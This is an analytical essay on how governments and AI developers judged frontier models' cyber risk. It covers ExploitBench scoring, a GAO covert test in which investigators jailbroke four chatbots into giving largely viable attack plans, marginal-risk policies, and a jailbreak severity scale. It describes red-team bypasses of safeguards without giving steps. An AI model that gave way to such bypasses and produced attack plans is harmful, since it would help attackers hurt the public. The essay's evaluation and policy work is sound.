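CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with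 the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

The official may have been right about the law, since a request is not legally binding. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main rival to switch off two models, so it had a strong reason to treat the request as a condition.

### The executive order of 2 June

The official cited an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it.

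The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The GPT-5.6 preview resembled this plan, but the framework wasn't due until 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Officials therefore seem to have used similarity to Mythos in place of a threshold they had not yet announced.

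Under the order's text, the section on frontier models can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. That is narrower than Axios's report that the order "bars" mandatory licensing, because the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. The White House could therefore truthfully say that the order required no permission and still have other ways to block a release.

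### What ExploitBench measures

The best public evidence for calling GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like" is its score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that Sol scored 73.5%, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview, 78% for Mythos 5 and 47.9% for GPT-5.5.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript code from web pages. The model receives a short description of each flaw and the developers' fix, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. It then tries to complete 16 steps, grouped into five stages, and software checks each step.

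The results show why the stages matter. For each stage, the table counts the flaws on which each model reached that stage in at least one of three runs. For the last stage, it counts only the final step.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain some control inside V8's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 12 |
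| Get beyond that protected memory | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The three models tie at the first stage, but only Mythos Preview reaches the last stage. In a separate test with OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 also reached the last stage on one flaw.

OpenAI's percentage combines all the stages into one number. For each flaw, it counts the steps that a model achieved in any of five runs, and then averages over the 41 flaws:

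score = average over flaws of (steps achieved at least once ÷ 16)

A model that completed the first 14 steps on every flaw would score 87.5% without ever taking control of the program, while one that completed all 16 steps on 30 flaws and none on the other 11 would score 73%. Sol's score could therefore reflect about 30 complete exploits or none. The text of OpenAI's system card gives the combined score but not the number of flaws on which Sol completed the final step. That number would be better evidence of how similar Sol is to Mythos than the percentage is.

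Combining five runs also hides differences in reliability. A step that a model achieves in one run out of five on average has a 67% chance of earning credit, and one that it achieves in three runs out of five has a 99% chance. This scoring rule probably explains why Mythos Preview scores 74% here and about 57% in other reports of the same test, which seem to average separate runs.

The testers' setup also affects the results. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that coached the models during a run, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8's protected memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to eight. Using one setup for every model keeps the conditions equal, but it doesn't guarantee that each model performs at its best.

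Sol may have had an advantage that the score doesn't measure. OpenAI says Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. If the two models cost the same per word, an attacker could afford more attempts with Sol.

### Why OpenAI rated Sol below Critical

OpenAI rated Sol High in cyber capability, one level below Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. ExploitBench tests only part of this, because it gives the model the flaws to exploit.

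To test for Critical capability, OpenAI had Sol search widely used software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of exploits. It made progress with one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. But it never produced a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue at length and how to develop them. ExploitBench removes much of that difficulty, because the testers have already chosen flaws that are likely to be exploitable. Sol could therefore match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and still fail to attack real software unaided.

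OpenAI did not give Mythos the same test, so the rating doesn't show that Sol was weaker than Mythos. Anthropic's FreeBSD demonstration is closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it covers one system and the definition requires many.

Sol can also write complete exploits in some settings. On ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress, it succeeded on about a third of the known flaws when it had six hours for each. That test switches off some standard defences, and OpenAI's table has no Mythos score for comparison. The security company Hacktron claims in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that a version of Sol that coordinates several agents built a working exploit for part of the browser with little human help. This is one company's account, but OpenAI's negative result doesn't rule it out, because that result applies only "under the conditions tested".

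Sol did much better than GPT-5.5, which was already public, in one outside test and only slightly better in another. In AISI's 32-step network attack, Sol finished seven of ten attempts, close to the six finished by the stronger version of Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.5 finished two. The security company Irregular tested the models on current software and hardware, where Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, a difference that could be chance. Both models found the most severe flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that this capability already existed in the previous generation.

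### Comparing the government's responses

The government treated the four models in quite different ways.

| Model | Who had access when the government acted | What the government did | How long the limits lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders | Nothing publicly | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Testers, before release | Asked for a limited preview | 13 days |
| Fable 5 | The general public | Required a licence for foreign access | 18 days |
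| Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners | Required a licence for foreign access | 14 days for some US organisations, 18 for others |

Access limits can justify treating GPT-5.5-Cyber more leniently than Fable 5. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders whose identity and work it had checked, and it monitored their use. CAISI had also been involved in testing GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* says that individual users of the company's most permissive cyber models needed stronger account security from 1 June. This makes it harder for an outsider to take over a defender's account.

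Mythos 5 was also restricted to selected partners, so access limits can't explain its treatment. While Anthropic needed a licence to give it to any foreigner, OpenAI was announcing cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. Those partnerships may have mainly covered the ordinary GPT-5.5, so the difference in treatment could be smaller than it looks.

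A difference in capability might explain it, since GPT-5.5-Cyber's score on a nearly saturated test doesn't prove it had reached Mythos's level. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos might also explain it. But officials have not published the measure they used or said why GPT-5.5-Cyber fell below it.

Safeguards give the government a better reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly than GPT-5.6. Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5's safeguards when the model was already on sale. Officials could ask for more testing of GPT-5.6 before its public release, so they did not need an emergency withdrawal.

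OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company also used about 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for jailbreaks. Neither figure measures how much harmful activity still gets through. OpenAI ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so ordinary users probably won't get the performance behind the 73.5%.

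The decision to end the preview is harder to assess because the public accounts don't give CAISI's results or explain which of Altman's "many changes" mattered. Two weeks of testing would not have reduced Sol's raw capability, if that was the government's concern. The testing may have resolved a concern about the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how strong the safeguards had to be.

By then, similarity to Mythos had also become a weaker reason to restrict a model. Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, had returned on 1 July, so a model as capable as Mythos needed safeguards about as good as Fable 5's, but its capability alone no longer set it apart from products already on sale.

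A near tie on ExploitBench is weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous, whether a company uses it to defend a release or a government uses it to delay one. But a short delay needs less evidence than a long ban. A gap of less than one point on a demanding test seems enough to justify two weeks of extra testing, even though some defenders had to wait for a better tool. Keeping the model from the public for months would have required evidence about complete attacks and how well the safeguards worked.

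OpenAI continued to reserve some cyber capability for approved users. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, along with two levels of access for defenders.

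## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

OpenAI knew that the government was testing GPT-5.6 and sent experts to answer questions. Earlier in 2026, a different agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, had tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. Its investigators obtained a plan for a violent attack from every chatbot, each in under 12 hours. The GAO published the results on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The test is good evidence that the safeguards on all four products could fail, but poor evidence about which product is the most dangerous or how much any of them adds to what an attacker could do with a search engine.

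### One test per platform

GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. In one test scenario the attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb, and in the other to harm the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The published results identify the platforms only as A, B, C and D.

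Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of those names cover several models of quite different strength, and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. So GAO tested the models ordinary customers used that spring, which were not necessarily each company's best.

The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform but got past them with commonly known techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander confirmed the device would detonate. Experts also thought the grid attacks would have an effect.

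GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". But those two seem to have been the only plans with exact dates, so one of them probably contained the wrong date. For safety reasons, GAO changed some of its checks and left some instructions untested.

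### What four failures prove

One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The 95% interval for each platform's success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, calculated by the method used earlier for AISI's network attack.

The four results together are more informative than any one alone. If the investigators' average chance of success across the platforms had been below 40%, they would have succeeded on all four less than 3% of the time (0.4^4 = 2.6%). This holds even if some platforms were much harder than others, because for a given average the chance of four successes is highest when the rates are equal. So the companies' failures were probably not due to bad luck. Investigators with this much skill and time could probably have repeated the result fairly often.

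But the results can't rank the platforms. If one gave way 95% of the time and another 30% of the time, both would fail in one test of each more than a quarter of the time. "Under 12 hours" also describes both a platform that gave way after one hour and one that gave way after eleven. Publishing the hours and the number of prompts for each platform would have been more informative, though one session each would still have been too few for a ranking.

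The different scenarios also make the models harder to compare. The inaccurate maps and overlooked barriers were in the grid plans, which may mean that those two models were weaker or that the grid scenario needed more local detail. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. It withheld the platforms' names to prevent misuse, which also kept people from ranking them on one test each.

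Chatbots that all give way under pressure can still behave differently on another kind of test. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* describes another 2026 study, in which only Claude consistently tried to discourage harmful behaviour, while Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Replika did nothing meaningful to prevent it. Imran Ahmed, whose organisation ran the study, worried about users who move quickly from a vague violent impulse to a detailed plan. A refusal or warning might stop such a user, even if it would only delay a patient investigator.

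Neither of GAO's scenarios involved CBRN weapons or hacking, so the test probably did not reach the extra classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use in those fields or measure how strong they are.

### Hours instead of weeks

GAO wrote that the details the chatbots gave were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. But it was concerned that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" had taken hours. It added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

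These are plausible claims about uplift, but GAO had no group of investigators working with only a search engine, so it had nothing to compare the hours with. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Anthropic objected to this. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate, though much of the report's persuasiveness depends on it.

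It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators assembled the plans from its answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, and GAO responded by pointing to its methodology. The source of each part hardly matters for judging whether a plan is dangerous, but it matters a great deal for measuring uplift, because the investigators might have produced most of the plan without the chatbot.

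GAO could have given eight similar investigators the same scenario and 12 hours each, randomly assigning four to use chatbots and four to use only a search engine without AI answers. This would have taken only 96 hours of investigators' time, in an audit that ran from December 2025 to October 2026. The experts would have needed to grade the plans without knowing which tools the investigators had used. If all four investigators with chatbots had produced a viable plan and none of the others had, random assignment would produce that split only one time in 70 if chatbots made no difference.

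If the search-engine group had also finished within 12 hours, GAO would have had to drop its claim about weeks and months, but the finding about safeguards would still have held.

### GAO's conclusion and Senator Hassan's

GAO concluded that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. The evidence supports the first conclusion. One round of tests can't show that a risk is growing, though stronger models and wider use make an increase likely.

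GAO also wrote that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. That claim goes further than the rest of the report, where GAO says it assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government agency.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had requested the investigation, drew a stronger conclusion. She said that a terrorist could log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours, and that the threat was "no longer theoretical". In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she spoke as if all four platforms had explained how to build a bomb, but GAO tested only two of them on that scenario. The 12-hour figure also comes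 from GAO's own investigators. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a terrorist less skilled at getting past safeguards might take much longer or fail.

Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She wants to require companies to show that a model's safeguards prevent this kind of misuse before they release it, and to hold them to a high standard in reporting users who attempt it. The GAO test is reasonably good support for both ideas, since neither depends on knowing how much uplift a model gives, but it would be weak support for restricting one company's model more than another's.

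### How the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But it said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it treats as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. That may explain why Grok was more permissive, but an attacker could also pay for an account.

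OpenAI gave the most detailed reply. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and apparently found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. GAO still obtained information it considered usable in an attack. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI was judging each answer while GAO was judging the plan, and a dangerous plan can consist mostly of answers that look harmless on their own. A company that measures its safeguards only by the share of bad answers could miss this problem.

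OpenAI also ran the old requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the ones behind the three bad responses and generally answered the others more safely. This is encouraging, but it is an easier test than GAO's because the requests were written for a different model. GAO's investigators could change their approach after each refusal, as an attacker facing Astra would. Hassan also pointed out that older models are still available, so a better new model doesn't remove the weakness that GAO found.

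Some safeguards took effect late. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended, and two platforms removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Deleting an answer does little once the user has read it. A late suspension could still matter in a real case, especially if the company also told the police, because preparing an attack takes longer than planning one.

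### The other barriers

An attacker with a plan must still get materials, build something that works and avoid being caught. Walsh told Cybernews that the AI can't go to the store for you. Homeland Security News Wire accepts that how much a weak chatbot safeguard matters depends on the defences behind it, but argues that most of those defences are "unfinished".

These barriers reduce uplift but don't remove it. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot raises someone's chance of having a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and the person has a 5% chance of completing everything else. The chance of a successful attack then rises from 1% to 4%. That increase is only three percentage points, but it quadruples the chance of success, and across many attempts it would mean many more victims.

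The example assumes that the chatbot helps only with the plan. But GAO found that at least one platform gave information that could help an attacker avoid detection, which would weaken one of the barriers assumed to remain. So the argument that other barriers limit uplift is strongest for the barriers a model can do least to lower, such as the need for manual skill or access to controlled materials.

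ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with an AI company's model. The shootings show that attackers use these tools, but they don't show uplift, because the gunmen might have managed without them. The failure in Yemen fits the view that a chatbot can't supply everything a difficult weapon requires.

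### The biological transcripts and public information

In April 2026, biologists David Relman of Stanford and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shared transcripts of chatbots' answers about dangerous biology with the New York Times. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information. GAO later conceded that its attack plans largely did too, but it considered how quickly chatbots could assemble that information a danger in itself.

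The transcripts have some of the same limits as the GAO test. They can't show how often a chatbot would give such answers, and a specialist reading them may fill in a missing step without noticing that a beginner would be stuck.

The companies' reply is good when a chatbot gives a single fact that anyone could look up, because the user gains almost nothing over reading the first page of search results. The reply is much weaker when the chatbot selects facts from many places, leaves out the wrong ones and puts the rest in order. Every fact may be public even though no public page contains the finished answer.

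Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts, all of them online, and someone searching alone finds and recognises each one 90% of the time. They will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. If a model raises the figure for each fact to 99%, they will get all 20 right 82% of the time, an increase of about 70 percentage points, even though the model has revealed nothing secret.

The gain would be smaller for an expert, or for a patient novice who could spend months checking sources, and larger for someone who would otherwise give up. In biology, someone with a complete plan still has to do the laboratory work. In controlled studies that included a group with only internet access, models helped novices much more with written answers than with finishing experiments.

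Anthropic's safeguards imply that public information can be worth restricting. When the company launched Fable 5, it blocked many biology questions that could be answered from a textbook. It did so partly because its classifiers were imprecise, but it would have had little reason to block so much if public availability made an answer safe.

Anthropic was right that GAO had not measured uplift. But GAO's test had no baseline, so it can't show that the uplift is small either. A company that says its chatbot only repeats public information could test that claim by comparing the chatbot with a search engine.

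The reply is even less useful for comparing two models, because one may use the same public sources better than the other. As in the twenty-step example, a small difference in accuracy on each fact could become a large difference over a whole plan.

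## Rules that measure risk against other models

GAO had no baseline for its test, but several developers' policies and a European code specify one that usually includes other AI models. Under these rules, a rival's release can affect which safeguards a new model needs, whether outsiders test it and how seriously its developer treats a jailbreak. Under the European rule, which is the most careful of them, equal test scores are not proof of equal risk. But even a rule that measured added risk perfectly could let total risk grow, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

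### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy behind its High and Critical ratings, covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same field. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

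Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI announced it in April 2025. They focused on a line, quoted by Fortune (2025), in which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" after such a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the conditions in the next sentence, and they make the clause much less alarming than that line alone.

The clause still sets a low bar for the rival's model, which has to reach High or Critical but doesn't have to be as capable as OpenAI's. High covers a wide range of capability, so a rival model that barely reached it could trigger the clause for an OpenAI model just short of Critical. The condition about overall risk therefore provides most of the protection.

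That condition matters more than the promise to stay more protective than the rival, as an invented example shows. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and those who get past them have a 30% chance of carrying out an attack. A rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers, and its weaker model gives the rest a 10% chance. Nobody can succeed without a model. If attackers try OpenAI's model first and turn to the rival's when they are blocked, about 5% succeed. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they stopped only 60% of attackers, it would still be more protective than the rival, but 15% of attackers would succeed.

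Equal capability would reduce this problem but not remove it. If OpenAI's model also gave attackers a 10% chance, the same loosening would raise the success rate from about 5% to 7%, because attackers could try to get past two weak barriers instead of one. In this example, loosening would leave the success rate unchanged only if the rival's model were equally capable and, like many open-weight models, had no effective safeguards.

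OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess this, the group reviews rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework doesn't specifically require it to disclose how much this comparison mattered.

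The clause may not last, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model. It still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so the clause was apparently in force then. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model.

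### Competitors in Anthropic's and Meta's policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 makes the decision to pause development depend partly on competitors. The company had previously promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for this change is that a pause by one company does little good if an equally capable rival continues. But if two equally capable companies both followed this policy, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models were, because neither would have a lead. A near tie in capability would then be a reason to continue, even though it isn't evidence that either model is safe.

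Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserves its highest risk level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Under a literal reading, a model could leave that level as soon as a rival released one that enabled the same attack. The word "uniquely" also makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that two models that perform equally on a demonstration would be equally useful in a real attack.

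### Europe's reference-model rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers risks specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. So a comparison with other models helps determine which developers have these duties.

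Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

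This would spare many developers unnecessary work, but it ties the duties to a model's rank. A model could still have every dangerous ability it had in 2025 and no longer meet the definition once much better models arrived.

Developers that sign the voluntary Code agree to assess each covered model fully before release and to have qualified outsiders evaluate it too. They can skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk, such as CBRN weapons, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. In that case they also don't have to give outside evaluators free access after release.

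A model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or has been through a full assessment, reported to the EU's AI Office, that found its risks acceptable. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

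- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- On quick benchmarks of both general ability and ability relevant to the risk, the new model's scores are all equal to or below the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
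- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

Equal scores therefore satisfy only one of the conditions. Mythos 5 shows why the others are needed. It scored slightly below Mythos Preview on two virology tests, but Deloitte's panel judged it more capable overall. A developer with those results could not claim the exemption by citing the two scores and ignoring the panel's judgement.

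Safeguards also affect these comparisons. The European Commission specifies that they are between single versions of models, and versions can differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but if removing Fable 5's classifiers materially increased the risk, a developer could not use a version with those classifiers as the reference for a version without them.

The requirement to know the reference model well also rules out most comparisons between rival companies' models. The Code treats developers as knowing enough about their own models and about any other model for which they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including its parameters. Anthropic therefore almost certainly could not have used GPT-5.5 as a reference for Fable 5. Even published weights would not be enough, because a full assessment also requires information about how the developer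 built and tested the model.

### What the European rule could miss

The third condition covers only differences the developer knows about. Quick benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a difference like the one Anthropic's planning trial found between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A developer that never ran such a trial might honestly report no known difference. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who would be most likely to find a difference.

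The Code partly addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. It doesn't give a number, and the margin would have to be large for many current tests. On a test with 322 questions, two equally capable models that each get about 54% right can differ by nearly eight points through sampling error alone. Reducing that to two points would take almost 4,800 questions. (Both figures treat the two models' results as independent. Comparing their answers question by question would usually require fewer.)

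Scores on saturated tests have little sampling error but can miss large differences between models. Developers relying on this rule should therefore have to use at least one relevant test that the reference model often fails.

Models that were on sale before July 2025 can serve as references without going through the Code's full assessment. The drafters name OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of that time. If one of these was riskier than its developer believed, the risk of a later model compared with it could be underestimated too. The comparison of gpt-oss with o3 had the same weakness.

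Small increases could also add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. The Code probably prevents this, though it could be clearer, because a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and an exempted model has skipped part of it. On this reading, a developer can still compare many models with the same reference. If that reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

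Some companies also have to apply more than one set of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework still defines the company's own approach and may use a different definition of catastrophic risk. An exemption under the Code would therefore not determine how OpenAI rates a model under its own policy.

### When a better model is free to download

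The Code's comparison for theft is simpler. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the worse model, so guarding it would mostly waste money.

This rule is one of the better uses of marginal risk. It requires the open model to be more capable, not just equal, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. But capability varies by field, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics shows. A closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks and better at virology. If its developer took "inferior" to mean worse on average, the developer could leave the virology skill unprotected. Requiring the open model to be better in every field relevant to severe harm would be safer.

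### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

During the dispute over Fable 5, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's bypass was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

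| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Output that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with AI | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
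| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is the uplift from the jailbreak, measured against what the attacker already has, including scanners, public attack software and, as Anthropic specified in its first outline, weaker AI models. The gain is also smaller if the jailbroken model gives many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work. This is good because a simple count of successes would score a reliable model and an unreliable one the same.

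If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has produced a serious new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

The rule about zero gain is sensible for judging an output, but it could underrate a technique. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak but demonstrates it only on a flaw that any model can find. An assessor who scored only the demonstration would give it zero and never score breadth, the axis that covers universality. The same technique might get the highest score if the assessor tried it on harder tasks.

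Anthropic's draft defines capability gain by how far "the technique" takes an attacker, which supports the second approach. But it doesn't require assessors to try harder tasks before recording a zero. Amazon's bypass would probably get CJS-0 if the assessor considered only the outputs Anthropic described, since other models could produce them all. Requiring a test on tasks that weaker models can't do would remove much of this danger.

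### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. In two of its three examples, someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool can, and those jailbreaks are serious. In the third, someone does the same with a present-day model, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the overall level are both zero.

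That result is right, but the example is an easy one because two things have changed since 2021. Defenders know about the flaw and have had years to repair their systems, which reduces the real danger. Attackers also have other ways to find the flaw, which reduces only the share of the danger that comes from the model.

A harder case would be a flaw that nobody has reported but that three companies' newest models can all find. No single model would add much beyond the other two, so each might get a low score for capability gain even though every affected system would still be open to attack. The scale would be better if it recorded separately whether other tools can find a flaw and whether defenders have had time to fix it.

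### The case for marginal risk

The main argument for measuring marginal risk is that withholding something freely available hurts honest users without stopping anyone. Anthropic applies this argument to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block the model from finding flaws that "other widely available models" can't easily find. Anthropic regards finding the rest as low-risk. If many models can find a flaw, an attacker probably can too, so it is better for defenders to use Fable 5 to find and fix it first. Anthropic points out that the US government has long favoured disclosing most newly discovered flaws for a similar reason.

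Fable 5's classifiers also block some ordinary coding work as a precaution. If answering those requests would give attackers nothing new, blocking them inconveniences users for very little benefit.

Restricting a model should do defenders little harm if they can switch to another as easily as attackers can. The argument against restrictions is therefore strongest when switching is harder for defenders. For example, a bank may have approved only one AI supplier, or its rules may forbid Chinese models, while a criminal has no such rules. Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese model during the July attack suggests that defenders can sometimes switch but would rather not have to in an emergency.

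When a developer withholds an output that other models provide, some would-be attackers will give up instead of looking for another tool, and others will choose one that works less reliably. But withholding a simple output that several free models give consistently probably has close to zero benefit.

Marginal risk can mislead when several developers measure their models against one another's. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with model A, model B or both, and a 1% chance with neither. Withdrawing either model alone would leave the chance at 10%, so each developer could truthfully say that its model adds no marginal risk, even though the two models together add nine percentage points.

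If B is an open-weight model, A's developer has a good argument that A adds no risk, because the risk from B is permanent. The argument is much weaker if both models run on their developers' servers, because a government could require both companies to improve their safeguards, or the companies could agree to do so together. A regulator should therefore assess similar hosted models as a group before accepting that each adds no risk.

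### How the baseline rises

The same problem appears over time. Suppose five releases each improve on the best available model by 20%, and each developer judges its increase minor.

| Release | Increase over the previous best | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 20% | 149% |

After five successive increases of 20%, the fifth model is about 2.5 times as capable as the starting model (1.2^5 = 2.49), even though every developer measured and reported its own increase accurately. The releases can come from five different companies, so even a company that tracks its own total could miss the trend.

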